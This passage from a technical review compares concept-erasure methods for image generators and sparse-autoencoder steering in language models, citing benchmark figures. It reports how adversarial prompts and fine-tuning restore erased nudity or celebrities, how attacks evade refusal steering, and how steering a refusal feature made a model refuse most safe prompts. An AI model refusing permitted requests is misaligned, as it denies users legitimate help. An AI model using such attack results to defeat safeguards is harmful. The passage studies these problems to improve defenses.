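ESD pushes the model away from its old response to one word, such as "nudity". AEGIS tries to improve this target by replacing the word with a learned vector that should lie near the centre of all the related words. Using the new target in ESD cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity from 76.05% to 26.06%. The full method also trains against adversarial prompts, as AdvUnlearn does, and weakens the part of each training step that would carry the weights further from their original values.

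In Li and colleagues' tests of AEGIS, UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity in 72.54% of cases after RECE, 64.79% after AdvUnlearn, 14.08% after STEREO and 8.45% after AEGIS. AEGIS had an FID of 17.43, compared with 16.7 for the original model and 18.27 for STEREO.

When Xiang and colleagues ran the same attack, it brought back nudity in only 2.1% of cases for RECE and 0.7% for AdvUnlearn. But the tests differ greatly, as the original model scored 100% in the earlier one and 39.8% in theirs, where a vision-language model counted only recognisable explicit nudity. A robustness figure for nudity therefore means little without the prompts, the detector and the original model's score.

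All of these methods address open routes. They don't reduce the overlap between concepts, although AEGIS is designed to limit the resulting damage. There is also no particular reason to expect their erasures to survive fine-tuning. AEGIS keeps the weights near the originals, which protects other concepts but makes the erasure less durable if closeness to the old weights makes recovery easier.

### Making the edit survive further training

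Meta-unlearning, which Hongcheng Gao and colleagues published in 2025, tries to stop people from training an erased concept back into a model. During erasure, it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the erased concept, and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning would also ruin harmless concepts that overlap with the erased one. Someone who tried to restore nudity might then end up with a model that draws people badly.

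Its protection depends on how well the simulation matches what an attacker does. A different learning rate, a longer run or new pictures might get around it. An honest user whose pictures resemble the erased concept could also set off the damage by accident.

The method may also damage other concepts, even before any attack. In the comparison by George and colleagues, a method listed only as "Meta", apparently this one, suppressed 95% of objects but kept only 36% of related concepts and 72% of unrelated ones. TILDE suppressed about as many objects but kept twice as many related concepts and 86% of unrelated ones.

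Accidental recovery is an easier problem. LASTING, a method Kim and colleagues propose for deleting photographs, looks for a slightly altered version of the photograph that the model can still denoise easily, and unlearns that version instead. After 300 deletions, the model could again reproduce 3.12% of the forgotten photographs, compared with 7.93% for SISS, the method LASTING builds on. Adapting LASTING to a concept would require searching around many different pictures of it.

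A simpler option for a company that updates its own model is to repeat the erasure and the tests after every round of fine-tuning. Nobody can do this for weights that other people have already downloaded, so the best available evidence for those is a stability test like the one in which UCE did well.

### Leaving the concept out of the training data

George and colleagues treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal that erasure should imitate. In principle, such a model avoids all three causes of recovery, because no prompt can produce a concept the model never learned, fine-tuning has no earlier weights to restore, and nobody has to separate the concept from related ones afterwards.

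Training-data filters miss things. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity, and CommonCanvas still produced Mickey Mouse. A narrower filter, such as the one that kept paintings out of the training data for *Opt-In Art*, can do better. Even then, a model may assemble a missing concept from parts it learned separately.

A strict filter on training images can also damage neighbouring concepts. Removing every picture with bare skin would also remove swimmers, newborn babies and much of classical sculpture. The main drawback is that each change of policy requires a complete training run, so filtering suits a concept that a developer can name in advance, such as nudity, but not a stream of requests from individual artists. Filtering also can't prevent someone from teaching the model a concept later, as the styles added to the *Opt-In Art* model showed.

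A retrained version of an existing model can at least serve as a reference. George and colleagues use a measure called FADE, which compares the probabilities that an erased model and a retrained one assign to each other's images and is zero when the two models are identical. For styles, TILDE scored 130, UCE 138 and ESD-x 200. SHS scored 150 but kept only 17% of related styles and had an FID of 171.3, so a fairly low FADE score doesn't guarantee usable images.

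### Filtering the output of a hosted model

An output filter checks the finished image, so it works the same way whether the concept came back through a strange prompt, an accidental update or an overlap with something else. It is therefore the only remedy here that can catch a recovery nobody foresaw, as long as the company runs the model itself.

A filter and an erasure can also each block some of the unsafe images that the other misses. UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity in 8.45% of cases after AEGIS, and the best detector in Chen and colleagues' tests caught 94.75% of unsafe images. If two defenses with these rates failed independently, about 0.44% of attempts would get through. The real figure is likely to be higher, because an attacker can keep searching for an image that defeats both, and the detector may do worse on the unusual images that attacks produce.

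Filtering leaves the activations alone, but it still involves a trade-off between related concepts. A filter strict enough to block every image of a horse will also block some images of donkeys. These mistaken rejections are easier to measure than damage inside a network, because researchers can run the filter on the unedited model's images of related concepts and count how many it rejects at each threshold.

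## Judging whether a finding carries over to another architecture

Someone who wants to erase a concept from FLUX will find that most published results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and that many of the tools came from research on language models. Whether a finding "carries over" to the new model can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **The method runs.** The new model has the parts that the method edits. UCE, for example, needs key and value matrices that act only on text.
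2. **The features are meaningful.** An SAE can train without errors on a new model and still contain few features that anyone can use.
3. **The interventions work.** Changing the features or weights removes the concept without ruining the images or losing neighbour concepts.
4. **The safety claim survives testing.** The concept stays away under every kind of input that the claim covers, including further training if the weights are public.

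Two models usually differ in more than their architecture. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, many times more than Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also has a different main text encoder, training data and sampling scheme. If an erasure behaves differently on FLUX.1, its transformer architecture may not be the reason.

### Detecting and steering in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of SAEs with simpler tools. It tested methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, using 500 concepts sampled for each of four layers. In the detection test, a method had to identify whether a passage contained a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering test, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

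Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
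| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, has an even wider gap between detection and steering, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. The direction that best separates passages with and without a concept need not be the one that makes the model write about it. Detection was also fairly easy here, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

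Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the automatic labels were poor. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to users' tags for posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, which they present as a difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report tuning it for each concept too.

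Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts whose features matched best, which makes the improvement less useful for erasure. Someone asked to erase horses has to work with that concept, even if the SAE represents others better. The result shows that some features are good controls, but a given concept may not have such a feature.

### Side effects of steering refusals

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how steering affects a model's other abilities. They trained an SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then fixed one of those features at a high value for every prompt. The table gives percentages. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

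| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher value, the model refused nearly all the unsafe prompts but also most of the safe ones, and it got fewer than half as many mathematics problems right. It never refused a knowledge or mathematics question, so over-refusal doesn't explain those losses. When attacks were spread over several messages, 29.4% succeeded against the written safety instruction and 32.6% against the strongest steering.

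### Simpler detectors at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had also disappointed them as detectors of harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them but did worse on new kinds of request. Extra SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

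A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction was also clearly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some information the probe needed. The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, although the features had helped them find flaws in their data, such as one group of prompts ending in brackets more often.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that this experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that generalises better than an ordinary probe. He expects interpretability to help most when nobody can collect data that isolate the concept. That isn't the case when erasing a nameable object such as a horse, because such data are easy to generate using prompts with and without the word "horse".

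Other work on language models has had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain from adding SAE probes to a set of simple probes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### Do image models show the same gap?

In U-Nets, Cassano and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could locate objects well, but steering with the same features often left artifacts. The gap was especially wide on SDXL Turbo, where every edited activation had a length outside the normal range and 61% of the images had artifacts. Replacing patches reduced the share of images with artifacts to 8%, but neither edit stopped the model from drawing most of the objects.

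Cassano and colleagues point to a possible shared cause, which Harry Mayne and colleagues had found in language models. A useful steering vector can require negative feature strengths, but an SAE's strengths are always zero or positive. An edit like SAeUron's sets a strength to a value such as −20, which the decoder never received in training.

AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept, so it is an imperfect guide to erasure, which has to suppress one. Eoin Farrell and colleagues ran a closer test in 2024, using SAE features to try to remove knowledge of biology from a language model. O'Brien and colleagues cite it as showing that this can work, while Smith and colleagues list it among the negative results.

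Language-model and image-model research also score success differently. An unreadable answer scores zero on AxBench, whereas a ruined picture can count as a successful erasure on the three UnlearnCanvas scores. This probably made SAE steering look better in image models than in language models. Smith and colleagues listed unlearning in diffusion models among the few "signs of life" for SAEs about a year before Cassano and colleagues measured how often such unlearning damaged the pictures.

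SAEs compare better with simple baselines in image models than in language models. In AxBench, which tests language models, steering with an SAE feature chosen by its label scored 69% as high as steering with the difference between average activations. In the tests by Xu and colleagues on diffusion transformers, the best SAEs scored 78% to 86% as high as a similar baseline. On RIEBench, SAE features beat edits to whole activations in most categories, but not in deleting objects. Before training an SAE to erase a concept, it makes sense to try subtracting the average difference in activations between images with and without the concept. This takes a few minutes, and the SAE is worth training only if it does better.

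### Forgetting and filtering

Language models and image models behave most alike when they are trained further after erasure. Unlearned language models recover most of the forgotten answers when trained on related material, and image models generate erased celebrities again after training on pictures of other people. The two kinds of model have little in common beyond gradient training, so it would be unwise to assume that a diffusion transformer will not also recover erased concepts. The result also depends on the erasure method, as UCE's stability shows.

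The effects of filtering training data are harder to compare across architectures. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. Filtering has removed concepts less completely in image models. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, could still generate nudity after its training data was filtered. Even a good filter may protect image models less, because the *Opt-In Art* model learned a painter's style from as few as nine paintings.

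The difference may come from what the filter removes. Hazardous biology consists of many separate facts, and a model can't learn them all from a few pages of text. A painting style or a cartoon character is much more compact, and a model may be able to learn nearly all of it from a handful of pictures. If so, filtering should resist tampering better for a broad subject than for a single character, in either kind of model. Comparing the published figures can't settle this, because the amounts of retraining data differ too much.

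### Editing FLUX's text layers

In Stable Diffusion, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors at every denoising step. If c is the vector for "horse" in a given prompt, a layer's key is always Wc, and UCE can solve for a new W. In FLUX, the key at layer l is

kₗ = Wₗ · cₗ(prompt, image, t)

The text vector cₗ now depends on the unfinished image and the timestep t, because earlier layers have mixed image information into it. There is no single "horse" vector to redirect, so an edit that works for one image may fail for another. In FLUX's later blocks, text and image tokens share the same matrices, so changing a matrix to redirect a word also changes how the layer processes the image.

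A closed-form edit can suppress a concept in FLUX, as Double Projections did for English springers in the small SAE-Audit test. But the edit has to be derived anew for FLUX, and UCE's results are weak evidence of how well it will work. UCE can run on PixArt's cross-attention layers, but PixArt uses the same T5 text encoder as DeepFloyd, where edits aimed at the last token of a name worked badly.

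ESD is easier to move, because it needs only the model's predictions. FLUX predicts a velocity v, the difference between the noise and the clean image, instead of the noise itself. Its noisy image is xₜ = (1 − t) · image + t · noise, which gives

noise = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

Substituting this into ESD's target for the noise gives the same formula for the velocity:

target v = uncond v − η(cond v − uncond v)

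The xₜ terms cancel because all the predictions start from the same noisy image. The calculation therefore transfers exactly, although the best learning rate, number of steps and choice of layers may not.

Other researchers have designed erasure methods, including EraseAnything and Z-Erase, specifically for diffusion transformers. EraseAnything, which Daiheng Gao and colleagues published in 2024, trains LoRA adapters and weakens the attention to the concept's word. Such methods will run on the architecture, but their erasures need the same tests as any others, with neighbour concepts, learned vectors and further training.

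### Sparse autoencoders on FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, the version that can generate an image in one step. Their first SAEs explained over 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of the features were dead, and fewer than 1,000 ever became active.

The cause was the shape of the activations. A few dozen directions contained most of the variance, to an extent that would be unusual in a language model, so the SAE could reconstruct the activations fairly well while ignoring everything else. Shabalin and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the activations before training:

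1. Rotate the activations so that their components are uncorrelated.
2. Subtract each component's average and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Train the SAE on the result, and reverse these steps when using it in FLUX.

Rotation and rescaling together reduced dead features to under 30%, and rescaling alone worked about as well. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem in other diffusion transformers, where good reconstruction didn't ensure a usable dictionary. An SAE recipe from Stable Diffusion can therefore run on FLUX, achieve a respectable reconstruction score and still fail to produce enough features.

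With the rescaling, a vision-language model could describe the SAE's features more reliably than individual neurons. ITDA, which builds its dictionary in minutes from actual activations instead of training one, got similar automatic scores. However, the SAE's features more often matched objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA's matched colours, textures and regions. The SAE therefore looks more suitable for erasing an object, though this judgment comes from inspecting features by hand.

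Steering was more limited. A feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon", but had no effect when it was "A person". Steering on all seven denoising steps caused visible artifacts, so the published examples apply it only to the first five. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but removed only small details. These examples are discouraging for erasure, which depends on this kind of edit and has to work for any prompt, but they come without a success rate for a set of concepts.

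Surkov and colleagues are more optimistic, stating in their conference slides that SAEs generalise to diffusion transformers. They show edits on FLUX Schnell with one step and FLUX Dev with 25. The edits suggest that features can change an image in FLUX, but they don't measure whether a concept disappears. In style tests by Xu and colleagues, single features worked in about half of the images, which is better evidence that suppression in a diffusion transformer is possible but unreliable.

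Most of these SAEs were trained on images generated in one step, so they may miss how features change when generation takes more steps. TIDE, by Huang and colleagues (2025), addresses this with timestep-aware dictionaries for diffusion transformers. These could help in choosing when to edit, but they don't by themselves make a feature's decoder direction a better way to remove a concept.

### Neighbour damage with a different text encoder

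Related concepts might overlap in the denoiser only because CLIP gives them similar text vectors. If so, erasing one concept from a model with a better text encoder should remove fewer related ones. Wang and colleagues used their overlap measure, κ, to compare encoders.

In SDXL's CLIP vectors, nine of ten concepts had a κ of 1. In FLUX's T5 encoder, all five concepts tested had a κ of 0 at each of four layers. The nearest concepts in T5 were still sensible, such as puppy for dog and palace for castle, but they were too far away to count as neighbours under the threshold. FLUX also receives a summary of the prompt from CLIP, which the comparison leaves out.

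Erasing a concept from FLUX with ESD severely damaged neighbouring concepts, even though FLUX uses T5 as a text encoder. In the table, "absent" is the percentage of images generated from prompts naming the erased concept in which a classifier didn't recognise it. "Kept" is the accuracy on neighbouring concepts as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Erased concept | SD 1.4: absent | SD 1.4: kept | SDXL: absent | SDXL: kept | FLUX: absent | FLUX: kept |
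|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 75.0 | 93.5 | 77 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 35.6 |
| Cat | 66.0 | 87.4 | 99 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| Castle | 88.0 | 83.0 | 91 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 40.5 |

ESD suppressed dogs about equally well in all three models, but the share of neighbouring concepts preserved fell from 93.5% to 35.6%. Unrelated concepts in FLUX survived at 95% to 99%, so the damage was mostly limited to neighbouring concepts. Despite this damage, erasure was incomplete, and indirect prompts still produced castles in 20% of FLUX images.

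As in Stable Diffusion, some of the loss for dogs is desirable, but the loss for castles and palaces is not. ESD's training settings may also suit FLUX less well than Stable Diffusion, and a test of one method on three concepts is too narrow to show that diffusion transformers are generally worse. It is still enough reason not to assume that retention figures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 will hold on FLUX.

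The overlap measure transfers poorly. Castle has a κ of 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, so the value has to be measured again for each model. Of the three concepts in SDXL, those with higher κ lost more neighbours, as the theory predicts, but a random ordering of three would match the prediction one time in six. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layer to measure, and a substitute gave meaningless results, with values near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

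### Generators that predict tokens

Some current image generators use an autoregressive model, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, predicting each one from the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI described the image generator it added to GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. Hybrid systems combine an autoregressive model with a diffusion model that draws the final picture.

Some of the mathematics of erasure still applies. ESD starts from a formula about probabilities, and the same idea gives a target for the next token:

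new probability ∝ p(token) · [p(token) / p(token | prompt)]^η

Suppose a token typical of a horse's head has a probability of 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "horse". With η = 1, its new weight is 0.2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.08, before rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. In 2024, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues trained language models towards a similar target in ELM, a method that erases knowledge of a chosen subject. An ESD-like method could therefore run on an image generator that predicts tokens, but we can't infer from this how many related concepts the generator would lose or whether it would start producing horses again.

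Findings about timing don't transfer to autoregressive models. In a diffusion model, the whole picture takes shape at once and later steps add detail. A simple autoregressive model finishes one part of the picture before starting the next, so "edit the early steps" would mean editing the top of the image. Tests that search for starting noise also have no direct equivalent, although a tester could supply the first half of a picture's tokens and see whether the model completes the erased object.

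Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are most useful for these generators as a guide to testing. Prompts that name a concept are easier to block than prompts that describe it, a classifier can count a ruined image as a successful erasure, and related concepts need to be scored separately. These points apply however the model generates images. In a hybrid, the tester also has to check both the language model and the diffusion model, because removing a concept from the first may leave the second able to draw it. Most commercial generators are closed, so an outside auditor can usually test only the finished service, including its filters.

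### Evidence by model family

| Technique | Language models | U-Nets | Diffusion transformers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the layers for a concept | Causal tracing points to middle feed-forward layers | Causal tracing finds scattered layers; changing the prompt in a few layers works better | Neutral prompts in selected blocks remove many concepts | Repeat the experiment; don't reuse layer numbers |
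| Detecting a concept with an SAE | Often worse than a linear probe | Locates many objects well | One feature detects nudity in SANA-Sprint | Carries over, but try a linear probe first |
| Suppressing a concept with an SAE | Steering has large side effects; results on forgetting are disputed | High suppression scores, frequent artifacts | About half of style images; only small details in FLUX examples | Weak in every family |
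| Closed-form text edits such as UCE | No cross-attention in ordinary models | Fast, but can damage neighbours | Possible in PixArt; FLUX needs a different edit | Depends on how text enters the model |
| ESD | ELM, a close counterpart, erases knowledge of a subject | Suppresses many concepts, with varying damage | Suppresses 78–85% on FLUX but loses most neighbours | Suppression carries over; measure retention again |
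| Recovery through further training | Common | Common, though UCE resisted unrelated training | Not established | Assume the risk until tests show otherwise |
| Filtering training data | Evidence of resistance to tampering | Filters miss things, and a few pictures can teach a style | Not established | Most promising for broad subjects |
| Predicting neighbour damage from κ | Untested | Useful ranking in SD 1.4; little evidence in SDXL | The measure fails on FLUX | Doesn't carry over yet |
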